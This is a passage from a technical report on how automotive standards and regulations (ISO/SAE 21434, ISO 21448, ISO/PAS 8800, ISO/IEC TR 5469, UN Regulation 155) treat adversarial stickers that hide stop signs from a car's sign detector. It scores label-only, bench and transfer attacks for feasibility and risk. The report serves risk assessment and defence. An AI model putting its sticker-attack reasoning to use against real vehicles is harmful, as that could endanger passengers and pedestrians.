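ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk from a vehicle's first concept until the manufacturer ends support. Companies have to adopt a cybersecurity policy, agree with their suppliers on who does what, analyse threats, validate the finished design and keep watching for new vulnerabilities after the sale. The standard is voluntary, although UN Regulation 155 makes a vehicle-level risk assessment a condition of type approval. It doesn't prescribe any technology, so a carmaker could comply without adversarial training or any other particular defence against altered signs if its risk assessment justified that.

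### Does a sticker on a sign count?

The scope, definitions and general clauses of ISO/SAE 21434 do not mention machine learning or adversarial inputs, but their general terms cover such attacks. The standard defines an attack as a "set of deliberate actions to realize a threat scenario", which includes putting a sticker on a sign. It defines a weakness as a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour". A model's tendency to misread altered signs fits that definition, although the standard's examples are more conventional, such as missing requirements, software bugs and outdated cryptography.

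Under ISO/SAE 21434, a threat scenario has to compromise a property of some asset, such as its confidentiality, integrity or availability. For a sticker on a road sign, it is probably best to treat the car's list of detected signs as the asset. If someone deliberately makes that list wrong, its integrity is lost, even if every program ran as designed. But the wording leaves room for a narrower reading. A carmaker could argue that the sticker doesn't attack the car, because the sign belongs to the road authority, the camera records it accurately and nobody has tampered with the software, and so leave stickers out of its analysis. Breaking into the car's computer to query the model is an attack on any reading.

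### The analysis, step by step

The standard's procedure is called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Applied to a missed stop sign, it might go like this:

1. **Asset.** The analyst chooses the car's list of detected signs, whose integrity needs protection.
2. **Damage scenario.** The car drives through a junction without stopping and hits a crossing vehicle.
3. **Threat scenario.** Someone makes the list omit a stop sign that is really there.
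4. **Attack path.** The attacker finds a sticker that hides the sign from the model, prints it and puts it up.
5. **Impact.** The analyst rates the damage to safety, finances, operation and privacy, each from negligible to severe. People could die in this crash, so the safety impact is severe.
6. **Feasibility.** Each attack path gets a rating of very low, low, medium or high.
7. **Risk.** Impact and feasibility together give a value from 1 to 5. For a severe impact, the standard's example matrix gives 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the four feasibility ratings, from very low to high.
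8. **Treatment.** The company avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk. It could avoid this one by never letting the car rely on its sign reader, or reduce it by checking signs against a map. If it retains the risk because it assumes the driver will see the sign, it has to record that reasoning.

Risk treatment decisions depend mainly on impact and feasibility, as *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) explains. The impact is severe regardless of how the attacker found the sticker, so the result depends on the feasibility rating. The standard sets no risk value above which a company must act. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, write that in their experience companies commonly reduce risks rated 3 or higher.

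### How to score feasibility

The standard lets the company choose its method, but an annex gives three examples. The most detailed one estimates attack potential, meaning the effort an attacker needs. The analyst scores five factors and adds up the points, and a higher total means a harder attack. The table shows the annex's example values as Breier and Hou list them.

| Factor | Levels and points |
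|---|---|
| Elapsed time to find the weakness, then develop and apply the attack | Up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 1 month 4, 6 months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity (access to the target) | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
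| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke tools 9 |

A total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low. Totals from different papers aren't always comparable, because some use similar scales with different numbers. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), for instance, gives only 10 points for an attack that takes up to six months.

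The annex's other two methods are much cruder. One looks only at the attack vector, rating network attacks high, attacks from an adjacent network medium, local attacks low and physical attacks very low. The other uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general scale for software flaws, and multiplies four numbers:

E = 8.22 · V · C · P · U

V stands for the attack vector, C for attack complexity, P for the privileges the attack needs and U for whether a user has to take part. V is 0.20 for a physical attack, and Breier and Hou show that E then can't exceed 0.91. An E of up to 1.05 counts as very low. Both methods therefore give a physical attack the lowest rating, however easy it is.

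A sticker's attack vector is hard to classify because the attacker neither touches the car nor joins its network. The risk is 2 if an analyst classifies the vector as physical, but 4 if they classify it as adjacent because the attacker only has to be near the car's route. Breier and Hou exclude sensor spoofing from their method and say it needs a separate interpretation.

### Three ways to hide the same stop sign

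The scores below are illustrative, not official, and another analyst could defend different ones. They cover three attackers who all want to cause the same crash. The first queries the car by driving it past altered signs, the second queries the car's computer on a bench, and the third designs stickers using a public model and hopes they also fool the car.

| Factor | Driving past signs | Computer on a bench | Transfer from a public model |
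|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over 6 months: 19 | Up to 6 months: 17 | Up to 1 week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Several kinds of expert: 8 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **26** | **30** | **5** |
| **Feasibility** | **Very low** | **Very low** | **High** |
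| **Risk, severe impact** | **2** | **2** | **5** |

Driving past signs would take 4,200 hours at the pessimistic end of the earlier estimate. The work needs an expert because nobody has published a search method that works with one filtered label per approach. A car, a printer and a laptop count as standard equipment.

The search itself takes only hours on a bench. Nearly all the time, assumed in the table to be a few months, goes into breaking into the computer and finding where camera images enter the model and results come out. This work requires both hardware and machine-learning skills. Breier and Hou count the tools for disturbing a chip's power supply as specialised, even though they can be cheap.

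Designing a sticker for transfer takes about an hour, and trying a few on a car takes an afternoon. The table assumes that someone with ordinary machine-learning skills can follow the published methods. This may overstate how easy the methods are to follow, since Wang and colleagues had to rebuild three such attacks with help from the original teams.

Knowledge scores zero for every attacker because none of them needs confidential documents. Breier and Hou recommend this score unless there is evidence that an attacker needs information they couldn't get from a spare unit. The window of opportunity scores one point because, although the owner of a car or a spare computer has unlimited time to search, putting the sticker on a public sign takes a few minutes unobserved.

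### Elapsed time matters most

If the optimistic estimate for driving past signs is right, the search takes 42 hours, or just over five working days. The time score then falls from 19 to 1 and the total from 26 to 8, which raises the feasibility from very low to high and the risk from 2 to 5. This change comes entirely from the analyst's choice of estimate, within a range that nobody has narrowed down by experiment.

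The scale exaggerates such differences. An attack that takes up to a month gets 4 points, and one that takes a little longer gets 17. That 13-point difference is enough to move the easiest possible attack to the top of the high band. Replacing an expert with a proficient attacker lowers the score by only 3 points.

Label-only attacks were meant to remove the need for knowledge of the model, but the time they take can make them less feasible under the standard's scoring. Suppose an attacker had to obtain the model's weights, rated strictly confidential, but could then design a sticker within a week. With an expert, standard equipment and easy access to the sign, the total would be 19, which is medium feasibility. Searching for a sticker by driving past signs instead removes the 11 points for knowledge but adds 18 for time, so the label-only attack is easier only if the search is quick.

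In other settings, an attacker can be just as effective without knowing the system's design. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) simulates an attacker who falsifies one signal on a car's internal network, its position in the lane. An attacker who knew the control system's design pushed the car 1.25 metres off course, and so did one who had only recorded normal network traffic. Without the need for design knowledge, the attack's score fell from 21 to 8, which raised its feasibility rating from low to high. Only 7 of those 13 points came from the knowledge factor. The other 6 came from assuming that the attacker without design data would also need less time and expertise, whereas an attacker who queries a car by driving needs more of both.

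### What the total leaves out

The transfer attack gets a high rating even though only 2 of 30 combinations worked in the four-car test, because none of the five factors measures the chance that an attempt works. But the standard defines feasibility as the ease of *successfully* carrying out the attack, so the total of 5 points applies only to a car that a ready-made sticker can fool. For other cars, the analyst could count the time spent on failed attempts, though even a month of those would raise the total only to 8, which is still high.

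When several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard gives the example of using the highest feasibility among them. If transfer works on a car, the risk is 5, however the analyst rates the two label-only searches. In Breier and Hou's terms, transfer *dominates* the searches because it leads to the same damage and scores no higher on any factor. The label-only ratings affect the risk only when the carmaker has good evidence that ready-made stickers fail.

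Pulling a bag over a stop sign is easier than all three attacks. Anyone can do it in a minute with no expertise, for a total of 1. An analyst might leave it out because it isn't aimed at electronics and would mislead human drivers too. A sticker's main advantage is that people may not notice anything wrong, so it could stay up for weeks, but the method doesn't score that.

In the lane-keeping study, ud din and Ahmed found a similar gap. Their stealthy attack and several crude ones all got the maximum risk of 5, although the car's monitoring software caught the crude ones far more often. They propose the formula

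R = 1 + I · F · E

where I and F are numbers for impact and feasibility, and E is the share of the attack that the best monitor misses. The stealthy attack then keeps a risk of 4.91, while a crude one that replaces the same signal with random values falls to 1.01. This isn't part of the standard. A version for road signs would need some estimate of how soon a passer-by or a maintenance crew would spot the change, and nobody seems to have measured that.

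### A costly search and a cheap sticker

A successful search gives the attacker a file that anyone can print. Someone who downloads it needs less than a day, no expertise and only standard equipment, which all score zero. Access to the sign adds one point, so the total is 1, and the risk is 5. The search itself scored 26 or 30, with a risk of 2.

An analyst could easily miss that an attack becomes more feasible once someone posts the sticker online. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes a tool that scores every step of an attack and rates the whole path by its hardest step. This makes sense for one attacker who has to complete every step. But if the path starts with a search lasting months, the posted sticker keeps its very low feasibility rating unless the analyst adds a separate path for people who copy it.

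Breier and Hou point out that the rules for testing smart cards rate identifying an attack separately from exploiting it again, while ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't. They would rate a known attack by what it takes someone else to reproduce it. On the bench, a published break-in might cut the work to a week, which lowers the total from 30 to 14. If one expert could then manage alone, the total would fall to 12, and the feasibility would have gone from very low to high.

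A carmaker has reason to base the rating on the first attacker, because the danger is smaller until someone has done the search. Treating every conceivable sticker as if it were already online would also give almost everything the top rating. The standard requires companies to monitor new threats, so a published sticker should prompt a new assessment. But publication can raise the risk from 2 to 5 overnight, and retraining and testing a perception model takes time. The affected cars may already be on the road, where vehicles often stay for more than a decade.

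A copied sticker may fail on another make of car or after a software update, because it was designed for one perception model. That is a reason to test old stickers on each new software version, but not to rate the attack as if every attacker had to design a new sticker.

Separate scores for the search and for reuse would be more informative than one total. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, similarly found that no single value could represent the effort of attacking machine-learning models in autonomous vehicles. They used four values, which the analyst has to interpret individually.

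### The Munich study of camera attacks

Researchers have applied the standard's method to published camera attacks. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), most of them at the Technical University of Munich, did so in *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*. They sorted attacks into eight classes:

- projected or displayed images
- printed images, stickers and 3D-printed objects
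- targeted light, such as lasers
- sound or electromagnetic interference
- attacks on image processing, such as scaling
- attacks on the rolling shutter, which reads an image line by line
- digital changes to the image
- attacks that delay processing

Their ratings cover 38 attacks, grouped below by the part of the system where each takes effect. Low means a risk value of 1 or 2, medium means 3, and high means 4 or 5.

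| Where the attack takes effect | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical world | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Camera sensor | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Image preparation | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Perception and planning software | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Kühr and colleagues rated attacks with stickers or printed images as low or medium risk. The five high-risk attacks in the physical world all used light or projection, and none required knowledge of the target system. The study is a poor guide to adversarial stickers in general because it deliberately leaves out generic physical adversarial examples and refers readers to other surveys for them.

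They also changed the scoring. Knowledge gets 11 points for full access to the model, 5 for partial access and 0 for none, so an attacker who sees confidence scores counts the same as one who sees only labels. The window of opportunity depends on the distance at which the attack worked, and targeted attacks get a higher impact rating. The researchers left out elapsed time because most of the attacks exploit hardware characteristics, which they thought distorted the meaning of that factor.

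The scale without elapsed time leaves out the main obstacle to a label-only search. An attack that required driving past signs for more than a year would score at most 7 points on that scale, which is a high feasibility rating. Under the standard's example values, the same attack would score 26 points and be rated very low.

Another problem is that Kühr and colleagues rated what the original researchers knew, which can be much more than an attacker needs. They gave SIB, one of the two attacks that worked in the four-car test, a risk of 2, partly because its inventors had full access to the model they attacked. But Wang and colleagues used SIB on a production car whose model they couldn't inspect. Removing the 11 points for knowledge would leave a total of no more than 12, which is high feasibility, and raise the risk to 4 or 5.

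### What ISO/SAE PAS 8475 would add

The joint ISO and SAE working group is also preparing PAS 8475, a supplement to the standard that covers cybersecurity assurance levels and targeted attack feasibility. Cybersecurity assurance levels set how thoroughly a company carries out its security work, and ISO/SAE 21434 already has four of them in an annex. Targeted attack feasibility is new, and *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) describes it as the feasibility rating that a carmaker wants an attack to have once the defences are in place.

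In the existing annex, the assurance level depends on impact and attack vector. If an analyst classes a sticker as a physical attack, even a severe impact, such as a fatal crash, leads only to level 2 of 4. GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) describes a draft with three levels (basic, intermediate and advanced) instead of four. In Wooderson's later slides, the level still depends on impact and attack vector, so the new document may not fix the low rating.

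A feasibility target could be more useful. Suppose a carmaker requires its camera supplier to keep the feasibility of hiding a stop sign low or below, so every attack path must score at least 20 points. The bench attack meets this target with 30 points, but would drop to 12 and miss it if someone published a way into the computer. The transfer attack misses it with 5 points, and securing the computer wouldn't change that. The supplier would have to make the model harder to fool, and could support its claim to have done so by running a label-only attack on the model with an agreed number of queries. But the draft puts these targets in an informative annex, so carmakers wouldn't have to set one.

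Wooderson expected the document to be published in early 2026, but it is late. The German standards body DIN's catalogue lists it as a draft dated July 2026 (*Road vehicles*, 2026), and Breier and Hou still describe it as "under publication".

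## Do the safety standards for automated driving and AI cover hostile inputs?

A carmaker that reads ISO/SAE 21434 narrowly can leave stickers on road signs out of its cybersecurity analysis, because nobody has tampered with the car. Its safety engineers could then treat the stickers as a cybersecurity threat and leave them out too, because the main safety standard for car perception excludes such threats.

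Safety standards cover parts that break and systems that perform poorly, and security standards cover attacks. An adversarial sticker is an attack that exploits poor performance, so it falls partly under both.

The documents below are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them compulsory. A company that claims to follow one has to meet its requirements, but introductions, notes and informative annexes contain only guidance. A technical report contains no requirements.

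### ISO 26262: nothing has broken

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) is the car industry's standard for functional safety. According to the introduction to ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), it deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The carmaker works out which malfunctions could endanger people, sets safety goals and takes measures against two kinds of failure. Random hardware failures happen when a component breaks, such as a memory chip that corrupts a value. Systematic failures come from mistakes in development, such as a bug that makes the software skip camera frames.

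A sticker can hide a stop sign from the detector even when the camera, chip and program are all working as designed. ISO 26262 assumes that the designed behaviour is safe and covers only departures from it. An engineer could call the model's weakness a systematic fault. ISO accepts that reading as possible but leaves the remedies to ISO 21448.

The 2018 edition requires companies to keep their functional safety and cybersecurity teams in contact. That could help a security analyst raise sticker attacks with the safety team, but the requirement doesn't oblige anyone to test a sign detector against them.

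### ISO 21448: is a sticker a condition or a threat?

ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but not well enough. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in a system's specification or weaknesses in its performance. An insufficiency becomes dangerous when a triggering condition occurs. For example, if a camera copes badly with glare, a low sun behind a stop sign would make the car miss the sign.

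The standard applies to emergency braking and to driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5. A sticker that makes the detector miss a sign looks like an ordinary triggering condition, and the introduction names machine learning as an area where such weaknesses matter. But the scope excludes "cybersecurity threats" and feature abuse, meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

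The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and its introduction gives the example of a driver who doesn't pay attention while using a Level 2 system. A note excludes intentional alterations to the system's operation from such misuse, but someone who puts a sticker on a sign alters the sign, not the system. "Feature abuse" doesn't describe this well either, since the person who placed the sticker may never have used the car.

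A table in the introduction assigns causes of hazards to different standards. An adversarial sticker matches at least four of its rows, depending on how the analyst describes it:

| Description of the same sticker | Row in the ISO 21448 table | Standards given there |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't read an unusual sign | Insufficiency of an AI algorithm | ISO 21448 |
| Something at the roadside confuses the car | Vehicle surroundings, including passive infrastructure | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and others |
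| Someone on the road predictably interferes with the system | Foreseeable misuse by other road participants | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| Someone exploits a weakness in the car | Attack on a vehicle security vulnerability | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The table is only illustrative, but the exclusion of cybersecurity threats applies to the whole standard. The natural reading is therefore that ISO 21448 covers a faded sign or one with a random sticker on it, while ISO/SAE 21434 covers a sticker designed to fool the car, even if the detector makes the same mistake in both cases.

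This split could leave a gap if carmakers read the two standards differently, because each team could use the wording of its own standard to treat the sticker as the other team's responsibility. Tesla's response to *PaniCar* shows how something like this can happen, since it placed adversarial changes to the environment outside the company's programme for reporting security flaws. The response doesn't show whether Tesla's safety engineers test for such changes.

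Even a team that considers the sticker may underestimate the risk, because SOTIF analysis depends on how often a triggering condition occurs. Suppose one sign in 10,000 has a stray sticker, and one such sticker in 1,000 hides the sign from the detector. The car then misses a sign for this reason once in ten million approaches, which a carmaker might accept. An attacker would look for the one sticker in 1,000 that works and put it on a sign at a busy junction, where it could fool the same model of car many times a day.

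Label-only attacks could still be useful within ISO 21448, whoever ends up responsible for attackers. Companies following the standard evaluate the risk from hazardous scenarios they don't yet know about. A search that needs only labels can find some of these scenarios, even in a supplier's closed model, and the sticker it finds may reveal a weakness that dirt or graffiti would also trigger. The standard also covers monitoring cars in use, so a missed stop caused by a real sticker could enter the safety process as an incident before anyone knew the sticker was deliberate.

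### ISO/PAS 8800: hostile input without the name

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI inside vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS) and contains requirements. ISO describes the specification's subject as undesired behaviour of the vehicle due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements". A detector that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign has an insufficient output, even if an attack caused the error.

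ISO sells the full text, but the scope, introduction and contents list are free. None of these mentions adversarial examples, attackers or label-only access. The introduction explains how the document relates to five other publications on AI and vehicle safety, but ISO/SAE 21434 isn't among them. Unlike ISO 21448, the document doesn't exclude cybersecurity threats from its scope, but it doesn't cover hazard analysis. The carmaker first has to identify altered signs as a hazard under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a similar standard, and then derive requirements for the detector.

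Once it has done that, it can use PAS 8800's clauses on deriving safety requirements for a model, choosing development measures, testing the model and monitoring it in use. Suppose the vehicle-level analysis leads to the requirement that small stickers must not hide a stop sign from the detector. The developer could then add stickers to the training data, test the finished detector on new ones and include the results in the assurance argument, the reasoned case that the AI is safe enough. The carmaker would have to choose the kinds of sticker and the pass mark because, according to the standard's introduction, detailed requirements aren't possible for such varied and fast-changing technology.

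The guidance closest to adversarial training seems to be optional. The more detailed contents list in ISO's August 2024 draft has a heading for "robust learning" in an informative annex, along with measures for redundancy and unfamiliar data. The final version also has a two-page informative annex on the safety-related properties of AI systems. That annex may briefly address hostile input, since PAS 8800 adapts TR 5469's framework for such properties, which includes resilience to attack.

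Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems* presents cybersecurity as one of the areas that PAS 8800 addresses. But the contents list of PAS 8800 suggests little more than a passing treatment. None of its dozens of headings is about security, though they are detailed enough to include dataset maintenance.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469: a whole clause on attacks

The most direct treatment is in ISO/IEC TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). This technical report covers AI in safety functions in any industry, from factory robots to cars. India has adopted it word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It discusses six properties of AI systems that affect safety:

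- the level of automation and control
- transparency and explainability
- the complexity of the environment
- resilience to adversarial and intentional malicious inputs
- hardware
- the maturity of the technology

The clause on malicious inputs distinguishes inputs that break the software, for example by overflowing a memory buffer, from inputs that make a model compute the wrong answer while the software runs normally. Developers can use ordinary IT security standards for the first kind. Adversarial stickers are of the second kind, for which the clause states that best practice and existing standards for non-AI systems "are not sufficient".

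The clause also states that a model running locally and connected directly to sensors, as in a car, is still open to attack. It notes that by 2017 researchers had shown that physical attacks on black-box models were feasible, and it mentions stickers on objects. "Black box" here means that the attacker can't see inside the model, which includes the label-only case. However, the clause doesn't distinguish label-only attacks from those that use confidence scores or a surrogate model, although these differences strongly affect how much effort an attack takes.

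The clause now seems to overstate the risk of transfer attacks for carmakers. According to the clause, adversarial examples generally carry over well between models, and the many publicly available pre-trained models make real attacks "seem very likely". Most of the stickers in the four-car test failed, but posters that imitate signs did much better, so the warning still holds for some kinds of attack.

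The clause's advice on defences is less outdated. It describes adversarial training, methods for cleaning the input and random changes to the picture, and notes that some cleaning methods have failed. If a developer relies on transforming the input, for example by resizing or compressing it, the clause calls for an evaluation against examples made with expectation over transformation (EOT). This is the closest any of these documents comes to specifying a test against hostile input. A tester could run the evaluation using only the model's output labels, as GRAPHITE does, but the clause doesn't set a number of queries, a sticker size or a pass mark.

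Not every system needs protection under this guidance. The developer first considers how an attack would affect safety, then who might attack and who might get hurt. The effect on safety depends partly on the camera and the preprocessing. If the only possible victims are the attackers themselves, the developer may be able to leave the protection out. That exception could suit a machine that only its owner can reach, but not a car on a public road, where a sticker can endanger passengers, pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

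Two notes qualify the clause. One restricts the document to keeping a system safe in the presence of an AI-specific security threat, and leaves control of the malicious action itself to others. The other states that properties which ensure resilience to attack "are contradictory" to those which ensure functional safety, which is too strong as a general rule. In the openpilot tests, adversarial training improved close-range distance estimates. Random resizing did show the conflict, because it badly distorted estimates at long range.

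### Turning the property into a test

TR 5469 gives developers a way to get from a property such as resilience to something they can measure. The developer first classifies the AI by how much the safety function depends on it and by how well existing standards apply. A sign detector that can make the car stop on its own would probably belong in usage level A1, where AI makes automated decisions in a safety-related system. The technology classes run from I, where existing standards are enough, to III, where nobody yet knows methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. Deep-learning models tend to belong in Class II or III. For a Class II detector, the steps might go like this:

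1. **Property.** The detector should withstand hostile input.
2. **Topic.** Someone might put a small sticker on a stop sign.
3. **Method.** The tester runs a label-only search for stickers, with 126,000 queries per sign, the average that GRAPHITE needed.
4. **Acceptance criterion.** No sticker that covers less than 10% of the sign may hide it in more than 5% of simulated views.

The limits in the last step are invented. Under the framework, the developer justifies such limits as part of an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. That is hard when nobody knows how often the attack occurs. The developer also chooses the relevant properties case by case, so a company could consult TR 5469 and still decide that its product doesn't need this property.

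*Use of Vehicle Cyber Engineering (VCE) testbeds to develop AI Safety enhancements* (Zachos and Seifert, 2025), a paper for SAE International, takes the same property as its example. It describes a teaching laboratory at the University of Detroit Mercy with hardware from real vehicle systems. According to the abstract, students can simulate an untargeted attack on a trained model that the laboratory provides. In another exercise, they manipulate the training data so that the model makes mistakes when it is later used.

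This is evidence that engineers can turn the property into a practical exercise. It doesn't show how a closed production model would perform. A student who receives the trained model may have far more access than someone outside a car, and poisoning the training data requires access that a label-only attacker doesn't have. The abstract also reports no success rates.

### Standards for the whole automated vehicle

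A sticker matters only if the rest of the car fails to correct the detector's mistake, so standards for complete automated driving systems are a natural place to address such attacks. ISO/TR 4804 (2020), an early attempt at guidance for these systems, had both safety and cybersecurity in its title, but as a technical report it couldn't contain requirements. Its successor, ISO/TS 5083 (2025), is a technical specification, so it can. Its title mentions only safety, though a title is weak evidence about the content.

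TS 5083 and PAS 8800 are meant to work together. According to ISO, an annex of TS 5083 applies PAS 8800 to automated driving systems. ISO also says that PAS 8800 leaves out the hazard analysis, which a carmaker can do under TS 5083 or certain other documents. A carmaker could therefore use TS 5083 to identify altered signs as a hazard for the whole vehicle, then use PAS 8800 to set requirements for the detector.

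UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It calls for a safety case from the developer, which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe, but it doesn't set pass marks for driving performance. The safety case could include the claim that the car stops at stop signs even when someone has altered them. The developer might support this claim with label-only tests of the detector and evidence that a map makes the car stop when the camera misses the sign. An assessor could then challenge the claim by looking for a stop sign with a sticker on it at a junction that isn't on the map.

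### What the committees are working on

ISO's group on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles has started a guide to using PAS 8800. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* gives the start date as 2 June 2026 and the planned number as ISO/AWI TR 25016. AWI stands for "approved work item", an early stage. The guide will be a technical report, so it can't add requirements, but a worked example with stickers meant to fool a sign detector would show carmakers how to handle a case that PAS 8800's headings leave out.

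In June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed both ISO 21448 and PAS 8800 as "to be revised", so there may also be a chance to change the main documents. Adding one sentence to ISO 21448 could fix much of the problem, by stating that a perception weakness stays in scope even when someone triggers it on purpose. The committee could still leave stolen keys, hacked networks and malicious software updates to ISO/SAE 21434.

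TR 5469 is also getting a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"* (Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi, August 2025) said the successor was still in preparation and would include ideas from PAS 8800. Because it will be a technical specification, it could turn the advice on hostile input into requirements.

### Safety case or cybersecurity?

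Wooderson and Ward lead cybersecurity and functional safety work at HORIBA MIRA, a vehicle engineering company. Their article with Nakanishi classes adversarial examples as a security risk, names traffic-sign recognition as a target, and discusses PAS 8800 separately under safety. ISO also separates security from safety, assigning attacks to ISO/SAE 21434. The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity lists adversarial examples in its scope, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

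Attackers adapt, which is a good reason to involve security engineers. A safety test usually measures how a system copes with conditions that occur on the road, but an attacker searches for the conditions it handles worst. Wooderson and colleagues point out that a carmaker has limited time to find problems before production, while attackers can keep trying throughout the vehicle's life and need to succeed only once. Security teams are used to this imbalance and to reassessing a product when someone publishes a new attack.

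TR 5469 supports including resistance to attack in the safety assessment. Under its clause on hostile input, judging whether an AI system is trustworthy includes judging whether its safety functions keep their integrity under attack. In a publication on automated vehicles, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) similarly wants testing procedures for AI systems to take account of the specific threats that AI introduces.

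One practical reason for this view is that safety engineers control most of the remedies. They decide whether to retrain the detector, check its output against a map or slow the car when the evidence is unclear. They must also ensure that a defence against rare stickers doesn't make the car brake every day for obstacles that aren't there. Rating a label-only search as very hard in a security assessment would not fix the model's weakness.

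Few people seem to argue that adversarial robustness is solely a cybersecurity matter. Wooderson and colleagues call for assurance of both safety and security, and the exclusion in ISO 21448 only limits that standard's scope. The disagreement is about who has to produce the evidence of robustness. The safety case is the better place for that evidence, because it is where the carmaker claims that the car will stop at a stop sign, and that claim is incomplete if a small sticker can keep the car from stopping.

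Safety engineers would still need help deciding how strong an attack to test against. Security analysts could set limits on the attacker, such as a fixed number of queries, a maximum sticker size and no access to the model's weights. The safety team could then measure how often the car misses the sign under attacks within those limits and decide whether the rest of the system compensates. This avoids having to guess how many attackers there are, although someone still has to justify the limits.

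In the table, "public parts" means the scope, introduction and contents list.

| Document | Date | Covers hostile input | Covers label-only attacks by name | Asks for a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018, second edition | No, it deals with malfunctions | No | Not against adversarial input |
| ISO 21448 | June 2022 | Excludes cybersecurity threats but includes foreseeable misuse | Not in the public parts | Yes, of perception and driving scenarios, but attacks are out of scope |
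| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Not by name in the public parts, though a misreading counts as an output insufficiency | Not in the public parts | Yes, of the AI system, but the public parts mention no attack test |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | January 2024 | Yes, in a clause of its own | No, that clause mentions only black-box attacks in general | Suggests one for defences that transform the input, but can't require it |
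| ISO/TR 4804 | 2020 | Includes cybersecurity, adversarial examples not assessed | Not assessed | Can't require one |
| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| UL 4600 | 2020, first edition | Not assessed | Not assessed | Asks for evidence in a safety case, attack tests not assessed |
| ISO/AWI TR 25016 | Begun June 2026 | Not yet published | Not yet published | Won't be able to require one |
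| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation in August 2025 | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

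## What do laws and public bodies require or recommend?

Unlike the voluntary standards described so far, a law could require a carmaker to deal with altered signs, whichever team does the work. Several binding rules require carmakers to consider attacks on sensors, but none sets an adversarial test for a car's perception model. The most direct warning about altered road signs comes from voluntary American guidance.

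### UN Regulation 155

The main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). It comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where many governments agree on common vehicle rules. In the European Union, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States doesn't take part in the agreement behind it.

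A carmaker needs an approval authority to certify its cybersecurity management system (its processes for finding and treating risks) and to grant type approval for each vehicle type. The certificate lasts up to three years. To get type approval, the carmaker has to carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test whether the protection works.

The regulation doesn't mention machine learning or adversarial inputs, but it seems broad enough to cover them. It applies to any car with at least one electronic control unit (a computer that runs some function of the vehicle), and the risk assessment has to cover every threat in an annex "as well as any other relevant risk". A carmaker that knows about sticker attacks would struggle to argue that they are irrelevant to a car that brakes for signs. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in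 Mobility* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) says that the regulation doesn't consider AI-related aspects and applies only to traditional software, which seems too strong.

It could still argue, as under ISO/SAE 21434, that a sticker on a sign isn't an attack on the car, since the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. But one example in the annex, in which someone uses a magnet to tamper with the sensor on a gearbox, supports the opposite view. The magnet gives a working sensor something false to measure without changing any software, much as a sticker does with a camera. The comparison isn't perfect, because the magnet has to be on or near the gearbox, and the annex lists it under physical manipulation of systems.

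The table lists the annex entries closest to the attacks in this report. The third column is an interpretation and not part of the regulation.

| Entry | Example in the annex | Part of the attack it could cover | Mitigation listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Light or an altered sign aimed at the camera | Security controls on systems with remote access |
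| 19.1, 19.3 | Extraction of proprietary software or cryptographic keys | Copying the model from the car's computer | Access control, secure storage of keys |
| 28.2 | Debug ports and passwords left over from development | Running the model on a bench to collect labels | Best practices for developing hardware and software |
| 32.1 | Unauthorised hardware, or manipulation of what a sensor collects | Inserting images behind the camera, or altering what it sees | Measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access |

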